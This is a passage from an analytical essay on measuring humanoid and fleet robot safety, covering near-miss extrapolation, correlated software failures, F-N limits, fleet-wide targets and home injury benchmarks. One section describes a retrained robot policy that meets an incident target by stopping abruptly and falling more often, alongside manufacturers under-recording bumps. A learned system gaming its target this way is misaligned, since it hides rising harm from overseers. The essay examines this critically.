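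In a smaller study, *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, experts who did not know the outcomes reviewed 38 construction accidents for seven possible causes. In all 13 accidents with a death or serious injury, the site lacked a safeguard that would have worked even if someone made a mistake. Such a safeguard was missing in only one of the 13 accidents with minor injuries. The work plan was missing or ignored in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones. The other five factors, which included poor hazard recognition, did not differ significantly.

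The researchers also compared the serious cases with 12 high-energy near misses and found no significant differences. They overstate this result as strong evidence that companies can learn from such near misses. Twelve cases are too few to rule out large differences, and the researchers had defined these near misses as ones without a safeguard, so the two groups were bound to match on that factor. A Dutch study they cite, by Bellamy, provides better support. It compared accidents involving the same type of hazard and found that fatal and non-fatal accidents had the same causes, but in different proportions. Ventilation failure, for example, contributed to 36% of fatal explosions and 13% of non-fatal ones.

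*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths at ten construction companies. It also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the recordable rate was random. This undermines the first result, because a measure that is mostly noise will rarely correlate with anything, even if recordable injuries and deaths have the same causes. The paper's total of 3.26 trillion working hours must be wrong, since it would mean the ten companies had more than 100 million full-time workers.

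The evidence is against using all minor injuries to predict severe ones, but incidents that could easily have been severe may still be useful predictors. SAIF, an Oregon workers' compensation insurer, cites an estimate that 21% of injuries fall into this group. Robot makers would need their own way to identify such incidents, because the construction study counted a near miss only if it involved more than 1,500 joules, and a 70 kg humanoid releases only about 580 joules when it topples over.

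### What a valid precursor needs

To predict severe harm, a minor incident must lie on the same causal path. A bin that lands in an empty aisle is a good predictor of a broken foot, because the same fall could break the foot of anyone standing there. A gentle bump from a robot's forearm is a poor predictor of a robot falling on someone and killing them, because the robot bumps people when it misjudges distances but falls when it loses its balance.

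The value of *p* must come from independent data. A manufacturer that estimated it from its own robots would have to wait for the severe injuries it was trying to avoid, and would need about eight of them to estimate *p* to within a factor of two. Human injury records are a poor substitute because they include injuries from ladder falls and truck crashes. To estimate *p* for dropped bins, testers could record how often people stand where a bin would land, and drop bins on a dummy foot in a safety shoe.

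*p* also has to stay the same when the robot or its policy changes. Suppose an update halves the number of bumps by eliminating only the gentle ones. The robot causes as many severe injuries as before, so *p* has doubled. Anyone who still used the old value would conclude that the robot had become twice as safe.

### Extrapolating from near misses to contact

Road safety researchers have a better method, which uses how close each near miss came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. If a robot and a worker are 1.2 metres apart and the gap between them closes at 2 metres per second, their time to collision is 0.6 seconds. Researchers can count encounters below some limit as near misses, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that this count does not show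 how likely a crash is.

For that, researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of events rarer than any yet observed. They put a minus sign in front of the time to collision, so that higher values are more dangerous and zero means contact. They then choose a threshold, such as −1 second, and look at how far the near misses go beyond it. If the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

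P(excess > *x*) = (1 + ξ*x*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/σ). With a threshold of −1 second, contact corresponds to an excess of one second, so setting *x* to 1 gives the share of near misses expected to end in contact. The next table assumes σ is 0.2 seconds.

| ξ | Share of near misses that end in contact | Contacts per 1,000 near misses |
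|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
| −0.2 | None | 0 |

Small changes in ξ greatly change the estimated rate of contact, and with 100 near misses the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is the difbetween adjacent rows. A lower threshold provides more near misses, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the formula may not describe the tail accurately at lower thresholds. The theory also assumes that the near misses are independent and come from the same distribution. Even a perfect estimate would give the rate of contact, which is higher than the rate of injury because only some contacts injure anyone.

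Few researchers have been able to check such estimates against real crashes. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) compares seven models with the 36 pedestrian crashes recorded at nine sites over five years. The models estimated 0, 26, 41, 79, 137, 566 and 698 crashes. The model that estimated 41 came close, but it gave 388,392 when the researchers used a generic crash formula. They could identify the best model only because they knew the actual number of crashes. A manufacturer whose robots had not yet hurt anyone would have no way to tell which estimate to believe.

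The near misses can also come from a simulator. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the tail to near misses in simulated traffic and scales the result up to a yearly number of crashes at each intersection. The method needs no crash records, so it would suit a robot that has not yet injured anyone, but the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of the simulator.

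Without crashes to check predictions against, researchers can at least test whether ordinary near misses predict more extreme ones. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) describes such a test using sensor data from Waymo's cars. The estimates were reasonable but usually too high, and some of the observed counts fell outside the model's confidence intervals. Robot makers could run the same kind of test with data from their robots' sensors. A good result would not prove that the model correctly extrapolates from extreme near misses to contact.

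### Early work on robots

No one appears to have published an extrapolation from robot near misses to injuries, but some of the necessary measurements exist. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checks that a learned robot's movements are within the limits for contact with people by calculating the kinetic energy of its moving end as a percentage of the limit. The limits were 0.49 joules for hands and 1.60 joules for the torso. If a robot recorded this percentage whenever someone was nearby, analysts could fit the tail of the distribution and estimate how often the robot would exceed 100%.

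Another possible precursor is a warning from the policy itself. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also uncertain. The monitor predicted 91% of task failures. The paper suggests raising the alarm on either sign alone if a failure could endanger people, which catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Predicting injuries from these alarms would still require data on how often such failures hurt people.

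Other researchers use extreme value theory to train policies that avoid rare, heavy losses, as in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The shape and scale of the tail depend on the policy, so a manufacturer that retrained its robots would have to collect new near-miss data and fit the tail again.

### When *p* is uncertain by a factor of ten

Suppose 50 warehouse robots bump into people once per 1,000 hours, and the best guess is that one bump in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The estimated rate is then one serious injury per million hours. But *p* could be ten times higher or lower, which we can treat as a 95% range. If the robots log *N* bumps, the two sources of uncertainty combine as follows:

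total uncertainty factor = exp √((ln 10)² + (1.96/√*N*)²)

| Bumps logged | Robot-hours | Factor from counting alone | Total factor | Serious injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 0.09 to 11 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1.06 | 10.0 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1.02 | 10.0 | 0.1 to 10 |

The fleet would log 100 bumps in 100 days and 10,000 in 27 years. The extra data would make the estimate of the bump rate very precise but would barely change the estimate of serious injuries.

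Counting serious injuries directly soon gives a tighter upper bound on their rate than predicting them from bumps. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a serious injury would put the upper bound at ten per million hours, the same as the top of the range in the table. The fleet would reach that total in 300 days, and if the best guess was right, it would have a 74% chance of doing so without a serious injury. Each injury-free day after that would lower the bound further, which recording more bumps would not do.

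Precursors could save far more time when estimating the risk of death. If one bump in a million was fatal, again give or take a factor of ten, 100 bumps would be enough to set an upper bound of about one death per 100 million hours. Showing this directly would take 300 million hours without a death. However, nobody has the data to say what share of a humanoid's bumps would kill someone, even to within a factor of ten.

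### Targets that reward the wrong thing

A target for minor incidents gives people a reason to change *p*. The easiest way to meet it is to stop recording some incidents, as employers already do with some injuries. A manufacturer could raise the force at which a robot's sensors register a bump, and the log would immediately show fewer incidents. Hallowell and colleagues add that a company that rewards low recordable rates is probably rewarding luck.

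A target can also make the robots more dangerous. Suppose the manufacturer retrains a policy to avoid bumps, and the robots learn to stop so abruptly that they fall three times as often. One bump in 1,000 and one fall in 20 cause a serious injury. The figures in the table are per million hours.

| Policy | Bumps | Falls | All incidents | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 1.5 |
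| After retraining | 500 | 30 | 530 | 2.0 |

Incidents fall by 48% while serious injuries rise by a third. This can happen without anyone cheating, because training to reduce incidents will favour any behaviour that lowers their number. Manuele quotes a 2004 bulletin from DNV, a risk management company, which describes a similar pattern in industry: companies that manage small incidents well have fewer of them, but their rate of major accidents stays the same or rises slightly. The quoted passage gives no figures.

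A regulator could reduce this risk by setting a separate limit for falls and requiring robots to automatically log every contact above a force threshold that the manufacturer can't change. Bumps would still help engineers find faults, and the record would be more accurate if nobody's bonus or licence depended on the number of bumps.

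## Failures shared across a fleet

At the average US death rate for workers, 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 100,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would kill 3.3 people a year. A workforce of 100,000 people has the same number of deaths, but they happen at many employers and for unrelated reasons. Investigators would trace all of the deaths caused by the robots to one maker, and perhaps several of them to one fault.

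If the robots failed independently, ten or more people would die in the same year about once every 450 years, according to the Poisson formula. A fault in software that every robot shares could kill ten people much more often than that while barely changing the average number of deaths per year.

### How robots fail together

Two workers seldom make the same mistake on the same day, but robots that run one policy all have the same flaws. A bad update can make every one of them dangerous overnight. A faulty batch of sensors can do this to part of a fleet, and so can an attacker who breaks into the system that distributes updates. Engineers call these correlated failures.

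The best-documented cases involve driverless cars. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

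A software update in August 2025 caused a more serious fault in Waymo's cars. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The cars received 12 citations in seven weeks but hit no one. The feature had been harmless until engineers changed a different part of the software, so the miles driven before August were poor evidence of how the cars would behave afterwards.

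Robots can also all stop at once. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, which police blamed on a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). No injuries were reported, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars. A humanoid that lost its connection might fall over, as Agility's early robots did, instead of stopping.

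### The beta factor

Engineers often describe shared faults with the beta factor model. It splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause, which are assumed to disable every similar component at once. β is the share with a common cause. Suppose a robot has two power switches, either of which can stop it, and each fails to open once in 1,000 attempts. If they failed independently, both would fail once in a million attempts. If β is 5%, both fail about once in 20,000 attempts, so the second switch provides far less protection than it seems to.

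The same model can describe a fleet. Suppose each of the 50 warehouse robots has one hazardous failure per 50,000 hours and runs for 4,000 hours a year, which gives four failures a year in total. With β at 5%, the robots fail separately 3.8 times a year and all 50 fail at the same moment about once every 250 years, so the average is still four failures a year.

This is a reasonable model of the Wuhan outage but a poor one of the school bus fault. Every car had that defect, but a car made the mistake only when it met a stopped school bus in certain circumstances. Most flaws in a learned policy are probably like this, so the robots will rarely make the same error in the same hour. To estimate how many people a flaw could hurt, the manufacturer has to know how often the triggering situation arises across all its customers' sites and how long it would take to notice and repair the flaw.

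### Limits on accidents that kill many people

An F-N curve plots F, the frequency of events that kill N or more people, against N, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. Suppose a chemical plant is expected to have a fire that kills two people once every 100 years and an explosion that kills 50 once every 10,000 years. F is then 0.0101 a year when N is 1 or 2, and 0.0001 a year when N is anywhere from 3 to 50.

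Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable after the operators had made improvements.

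To get limits for other numbers of deaths, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, withdrawn instructions for inspectors of major hazard sites, drew a line through this point with a slope of −1. Sykora, Holicky and colleagues (2018), in *Human safety criteria for risk-based structural design*, give the general formula for such lines:

F ≤ *a* × N^(−*k*)

For the British line, *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01 a year, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Sykora and colleagues associate Belgium and the Netherlands with a steeper line, where *k* is 2 and such an accident must be a hundred times as rare. The table starts both lines from the British limit for ten deaths to show the effect of the slope alone. The actual Dutch limits start elsewhere.

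| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose that once a century a bad update to the 100,000 robots kills ten people before the maker withdraws it. This adds 0.1 deaths a year, or about 3% of the 3.3 expected from ordinary failures. The Swiss railway weighting for large accidents would raise that figure to about 10%. A regulator who looked only at the average would hardly notice the update, even though such an event is ten times as frequent as the British line allows.

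### Whether the British limit fits robots

HSE wrote its criterion for a single event at a "single major industrial activity", such as a chemical works. Ten people killed by ten robots in different towns over several weeks may not count as one event. Hospitals could cope easily, and no community would lose ten people at once. The maker might also be able to intervene after the first death, which nobody can do in an explosion.

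The argument for counting these deaths together is that they have one cause, which the maker could have prevented with one better decision. HSE's definition does not require the activity to be in one place, since its examples include a cross-country pipeline and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Grouping deaths by cause seems right because the limit would be meant to make manufacturers control shared faults. However, HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

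Deciding which population the line should cover is harder. If the 100,000 robots work in 2,000 warehouses with 50 robots each, and the bad update kills one person at each of ten warehouses, any given warehouse has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of such a death. The line allows a single death once every 100 years, so the risk at each warehouse is 1/200 of the limit. If the line covers the whole fleet, the same update is ten times over the limit.

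The line is also absurdly strict for ordinary failures when applied to the whole fleet. Single-death accidents, at 3.3 a year, are 330 times as frequent as it allows. A site exactly on the line for every size of accident up to 1,000 deaths would average only 0.075 deaths a year. The line was meant for one site, and no national activity with tens of thousands of workers could be expected to meet it. Sykora and colleagues found the same problem with limits for buildings and bridges. Published figures differed by more than a factor of 100, mainly because some covered large groups of structures and others a single building or beam.

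A regulator could apply an F-N line only to shared faults and keep the hourly limits for separate failures. It would still have to choose a new value of *a* for a fleet, and the Canvey Island decision is of little use in choosing one.

HSE's withdrawn guidance says that research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight, and tells inspectors to base their judgements on the expected number of deaths instead. It also says that HSE did not, at the time, force companies to reduce purely societal risks. But governments do react strongly to shared failures. After the Wuhan outage, China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. It probably would not have done so if a hundred cars had broken down on a hundred different days. Such reactions give manufacturers good reason to fear shared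 faults, but they are a weaker reason to give ten deaths from one failure more weight than ten separate deaths.

### Showing that bad updates are rare

A large fleet quickly produces evidence about separate failures, but not about shared ones. The 100,000 robots would run for 200 million hours a year, but if they all receive the same updates, those hours provide only one year of evidence about how often an update kills ten people. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without such an update, or 36,000 updates in a row if the maker updated the robots every month.

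Milder shared faults are common. Waymo recalled its software over the school buses in December 2025, and The Next Web (2026) reports a second recall, over flooding, by the following May. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For a robot maker with three shared faults a year to stay within the British line, no more than one in 3,000 of those faults could kill ten people.

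Manufacturers have more control over how far a fault spreads. Suppose the bad update would kill ten people in eight weeks, the time Waymo took to get from the first known school bus error to the last repair. If the maker gave the update to only 1,000 robots for those eight weeks, the expected number of deaths would fall to 0.1. A death would then be unlikely, so the maker would need another warning sign, such as injuries. If the fault injured 100 people for every one it killed, those robots would injure about ten. At the like-for-like warehouse benchmark they would injure 0.3 people, so the problem would be obvious.

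A staged release works less well for a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, such as low winter sun, and not at all against an attacker who can reach every robot at once. It also delays repairs. Waymo installed its school bus fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and the last related citation dates from 14 November. A separate safety controller protects in all these cases, provided neither the update nor the attacker can change it. But every robot would also share any fault in the controller's design.

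### Aiming for no incidents in the whole fleet

Car engineers have proposed a target that depends on fleet size, called effectively no fleet incidents (ENFLI). Under this rule, presented in Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), nobody should expect even one critical event over the life of a product. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2023 workshop paper by Stellet, Ebel and Müller. The Fraunhofer (2025) programme lists Ebel, who works for the car supplier Bosch, as a speaker on acceptance criteria at the conference where the proposal appeared.

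The argument starts from a limit that looks very strict, 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. If a company sells 100,000 cars with a driver assistance system, and each owner uses it for 1,000 hours, the expected number of deaths is

10⁻⁹ × 100,000 × 1,000 = 0.1

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Fraunhofer argues that this does not match the record of mature safety-critical car systems, and that MEM, GAMAB, ALARP and positive risk balance all have the same weakness.

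ENFLI preferably counts violations of safety goals instead of deaths. A safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as that a car must not brake hard for no reason. Some violations are much more dangerous than others, so engineers estimate what share of each kind would be as critical as the worst malfunctions. The simplest method uses the car industry's four integrity levels, from A to D. A violation at level D counts as 1, and a violation at each lower level counts a tenth as much as one at the level above it.

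Suppose a robot maker expects the following violations over the life of its whole fleet, and has assigned the levels by analogy with cars.

| Violation | Level | Expected number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls on a person | D | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Arm swings at head height | C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Bin falls into an occupied aisle | B | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 6.31 | | 0.10 |

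The fleet again has about a 10% chance of a critical event. Most of that comes from dropped bins, even though each one is given little weight. If experts had put dropped bins at level C, the total would be 0.64 and the chance 47%. Fraunhofer acknowledges that integrity levels usually reflect the worst case rather than the average, and that the method may be unusable if experts can't make a reasonable judgement. Experts may often be unable to make one for a new kind of robot.

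The next table applies the idea to robots that each work 20,000 hours over their lives. The last column shows the rate that would keep the chance of a critical event at 1%.

| Robots sold | Chance of an event at 10⁻⁹ per hour | Rate for a 1% chance, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 18% | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100,000 | 86% | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

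One objection is that this penalises companies for selling more robots. A company that sells 100 times as many robots has to make each one 100 times as safe, even though the risk to a worker beside one robot doesn't depend on how many others were sold. A hundred companies that sold 1,000 robots each would together be allowed one expected critical event, while a single company that sold all 100,000 would be allowed only 0.01. A manufacturer might split itself into smaller firms to get a looser target.

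ENFLI also does not account for the size of an event. In the car example, if the same 0.1 expected deaths came from a shared fault that killed ten people at a time, the chance of any event would fall from 10% to 1%. The fleet would look safer under ENFLI, even though its expected deaths would be the same and its risk of a disaster would be greater.

The objection about sales is much weaker for shared faults than for separate ones. If a hundred companies each write the software for 1,000 robots, a bad update from one company reaches only its own 1,000, whereas a bad update from a single supplier would reach all 100,000. The larger company also has more data for finding faults and can spread the cost of a staged release over more robots. A limit that tightens as the fleet grows is therefore reasonable for faults in shared software, while an ordinary hourly limit is fairer for a worn joint or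 a broken gripper.

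## Home accident statistics and domestic robots

Warehouse operators employ working-age adults, know how many hours they work and must log their injuries. In a home, the people near a robot may include crawling babies, older people with brittle bones and guests who have never seen the machine. Nobody records how long they spend near it, and no employer has to report their injuries.

*Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States* (Schroeder, 2026) estimates that Americans had 11.5 medically treated injuries related to consumer products per 100 people in 2024. The rate varied widely with age, and was 15.3 for children aged one to four and 30.1 for people aged 85 and over.

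### Where home injury data come from

Schroeder works for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which collects injury records from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The 2024 sample implies 15.1 million emergency visits for injuries related to consumer products. Adding a statistical model's estimate of people treated elsewhere, such as in doctors' offices, brings the total to 38.8 million. These figures include sports injuries and injuries where the product was not at fault, such as when somebody trips on a sound staircase.

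CPSC's hospital sample is too small to find rare hazards quickly. Based on 1,432 recorded cases, CPSC estimated 57,658 injuries from cookers and ovens in 2024, or about 40 injuries for each case. If a faulty home robot sent 40 people to hospital in a year, the sample would contain one of them on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The agency's published product groups do not include robots, so an analyst would also have to search the case descriptions. CPSC (2026) acknowledges that 14 states had no participating hospital. It expects a replacement system that takes electronic records from all 50 states to be fully working by the start of 2027.

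Changes in the sample can also look like changes in safety. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* reports that emergency visits rose 18% in 2024, but most of that rise was probably an artefact, because CPSC switched to a new set of hospitals that year. After Schroeder adjusted the earlier figures to match the new sample, the rate of medically treated injuries rose by only about 6%.

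The National Safety Council estimates that 30.2 million Americans had an injury at home in 2024 that led to a medical consultation, more than at work, in public places and in car crashes combined. It also counts 107,800 preventable deaths in the home. These totals do not show whose mistake caused the injuries or deaths.

European data are patchier. ANEC (2020), which represents consumers in standards-setting, put the EU total at about 20 million home and leisure accidents a year, with consumer products involved in 11 million injuries, and called for more reliable data. *The epidemiology of home injuries admitted to hospitals in Europe*, by Alves, Pitidis and colleagues, used hospital records from 2018 to 2022. Falls caused 56% of the injuries, and people aged 75 and over had 5.6 times the odds of being admitted. The records contain little information about how many hours people spent at home.

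### From injuries to an hourly rate

The United States does have an estimate of those hours, because the government asks a sample of people aged 15 and over to describe their previous day. Sherwood News' *Americans are spending more time at home and alone* uses this survey to put time at home in 2024 at 9.1 hours a day, excluding sleep and grooming. For 340 million people, that is

340 million × 9.1 × 365 ≈ 1.13 trillion hours a year

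Dividing 30.2 million injuries by this figure gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour at home. The Council's equivalent estimate of 3.95 million work injuries gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at work, so the hourly injury rate is roughly twice as high at home. The calculation assumes that young children spend as much time at home as everyone else, but they probably spend more.

Many of these injuries are unrelated to anything a robot would do. The next table uses Schroeder's figures to exclude the largest such groups, then takes 5% of the remainder, the share of warehouse injuries assumed earlier to be caused by a colleague.

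| Injuries included | Number a year | Per waking hour at home |
|---|---|---|
| All home injuries | 30.2 million | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Without stairs, ramps, landings and floors | 22.4 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Also without beds, baths and showers | 18.0 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% of the remainder | 0.9 million | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The subtraction is rough. It removes too many injuries because Schroeder's figures include those on stairs outside the home. It also removes some injuries that a robot could cause, for example by leaving a laundry basket on the landing. For a care robot that helps people out of the bath, the bath injuries should be added back.

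The death rate changes far more. Poisonings, mostly drug overdoses, killed 58,300 people at home in 2024, and falls killed 32,500. Excluding these deaths lowers the rate from 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, close to the US rate at work. A manufacturer that used the unadjusted figure would allow its robots more than six times as many deaths, largely because that figure includes drug overdoses.

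### A benchmark for cooking

Looking at a single task gives a better estimate than using the 5% borrowed from warehouses, because there are separate figures for the time people spend on the task and for some of the injuries it causes.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), people aged 15 and over spent an average of 0.71 hours a day preparing food and cleaning up in 2025. CPSC's rates imply a population of about 278 million in this age group, which gives a total of about 72 billion hours a year. In 2024, emergency departments treated roughly 540,000 injuries involving cookers, small kitchen appliances and knives, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of preparing food and cleaning up. Three quarters of these injuries involved knives, including some that happened during other tasks, such as opening parcels.

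No published figure gives the number of these injuries caused by someone else's cooking. Injuries to young children offer a rough indication, since a two-year-old burned by a cooker was almost certainly not the one cooking. CPSC's figures include 11,778 injuries to under-fives from cookers and small appliances. The Californian fire service OCFA reports about 12,000 emergency visits a year for scalds from hot food or drink that someone was serving or had spilled, and more than half involve under-fives.

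| Injuries counted as harm to others | Number a year | Per cooking hour | Injury-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving and spill scalds, under-fives | 6,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 36 million |
| Also cookers and appliances, under-fives | 17,800 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| Also ages 5 to 14, all other serving scalds and 5% of knife injuries | 55,800 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 million |

The middle row is the most defensible, but the true figure could be three times as high or a third as high. Sampling error accounts for a small part of this uncertainty, at about 18% either way for cooker injuries. More of it comes from deciding which injuries to count. The data include some children who were playing with a cooker while nobody was cooking, and one injury can appear under several products. The data mostly omit older relatives whom the cook scalded.

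*Scald Burns in Children Under 3 Years* (Froehlich, Schomberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check. Scalds that happened when a small child grabbed or pulled something other than an appliance rose from 2,889 to 5,223 over the decade to 2022, and the later figure is close to the 6,000 in the first row. But the figures are only approximate, because the abstract lists more sampled cases than estimated national cases, which can't be right.

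The cooking benchmark of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ looks more than four times as strict as the warehouse figure for harm to others, in large part because it counts only emergency visits. Across all products, there are 2.6 medically treated injuries for every emergency visit, and scaling the benchmark by that ratio gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. Testing the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ figure would take 33,000 household robots running for a year, if each cooked for an hour a day and hurt nobody.

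The average also combines homes with and without small children. If a child under five were present for one cooking hour in five, the rate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ during those hours and close to zero otherwise. A robot that worked only for families with toddlers and just met the national average would therefore be five times as safe as the parents it replaced.

Whether to credit a robot with the injuries it prevents is more contentious in the home than in a warehouse. Suppose a cooking robot sends somebody to hospital once per million hours. It would prevent nearly 90% of cooking injuries, because people would no longer cut their own fingers, but it would injure bystanders four times as often as human cooks do. In a family, most of the benefit would go to the parent who used to cook, while a toddler would bear most of the new risk.

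### Hot liquids and kitchen fires

*Comparison of accidental pediatric scald burns in a tertiary care center* explains that spills usually occur when a child gets in the way of an adult carrying hot liquid, or plays with the container. A warehouse robot should normally stop abruptly when someone steps in front of it, but a home robot carrying soup might pour it over the child if it did the same. The home robot needs a covered bowl, a low carrying height or a slower stop, and it must not leave the bowl near the edge of a table, where a child could pull it down later.

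Fires are the rarer and more serious hazard. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Cooking Fire Trends (2014-2023)* reports 167,800 cooking fires in 2023, with 2,500 injuries and 125 deaths. That is one fire per 430,000 cooking hours and 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, including the deaths of cooks. A manufacturer could support a claim that its robot matches the human fire rate with about 1.3 million cooking hours without a fire, while the same claim about deaths would take 1.7 billion hours without a death. A robot might do well on the fire test, since most home cooking fires start when someone leaves food unattended, and a robot would have no need to leave the stove.

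### Cleaners, carers and lawnmowers

A household that buys a robot may be replacing a paid cleaner or carer rather than work its members did themselves. In that case, paid workers would be a fairer comparison, as for-hire drivers are for robotaxis, but nobody appears to publish how often cleaners and carers injure the people they work for. A carer's mistakes, such as letting someone slip while being moved from bed to chair, can also be hard to tell apart from the falls that frail people have anyway.

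Lawnmower injuries are much better documented. The CPSC estimates that they led to 93,027 emergency visits in 2024, and 16% of these patients were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 12% for cookers. Americans spend about 19 billion hours a year on lawn and garden care. If half of that is mowing, the injury rate is around 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 39 times the middle cooking benchmark.

Households may not accept the same rate from a robot. Children under five had fewer than 1% of the mower injuries, so most of the victims were probably the people pushing the mower, who had chosen to use it and could switch it off. If the comparison counted only injuries to bystanders, the acceptable rate for robots would be much lower.

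Robot vacuums are the only robots familiar to many households. CPSC does not list them separately and presumably includes some of the injuries they cause under cleaning equipment, along with those from mops and mild detergents. Even a good injury record for them would mainly be evidence about tripping, because a machine a few inches high cannot fall on a child or carry a kettle.

### ISO 13482 and the first home humanoids

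The main safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, devices that physically assist a user and machines that carry people. The draft second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, expands the scope to service robots for personal and commercial use, but excludes industrial and medical robots. It bases requirements on the conditions under which a robot touches a person, and adds material on functional safety. The final draft was registered for approval in July 2025 and was still pending eleven months later.

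The 2024 draft from ISO contained no requirements for transporting people or operating in road traffic. Excluding transport could leave a gap for frail adults, who may want a robot to carry them from bed to bathroom. ISO's summary of the new edition also does not mention a maximum injury rate. A manufacturer could presumably follow the standard and still not know whether its robot scalds children more often than parents do. It might borrow contact limits from industry, but those come from tests on healthy adults.

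The robot maker 1X opened orders in October 2025 for NEO, a home humanoid that weighs about 30 kg, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. NEO is less than half the weight of many factory humanoids, but if it toppled like a pole it would still release about 250 joules, which could be dangerous to a toddler underneath it. 1X also offered to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Hours under remote control provide little evidence of how safe the robot is when it acts on its own, so any injury record should separate remote-controlled hours from autonomous ones. Remote control also makes security more important, and Sárosi found that researchers address security less often than physical safety.

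No maker of a home humanoid appears to have published injury counts together with operating hours, and early figures would be weak evidence anyway. If 1,000 robots each worked two hours a day for a year without hurting anyone, the upper bound on their injury rate would still be 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 17 times the middle cooking benchmark.

### What a success rate tells a buyer

Without injury figures, buyers are likely to rely on how often a robot completes its tasks. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how people without robotics training interpret this success rate. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks that real robot arms had attempted, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. Before watching a video of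 each attempt, participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures.

Higher success rates made participants more comfortable with the robot doing the task in their own home, and more willing to trust it alone. Descriptions of failures did not increase comfort, although most participants called them useful. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its average success rate was about 76%. A robot that cooked dinner every night with that success rate would fail about 88 times a year.

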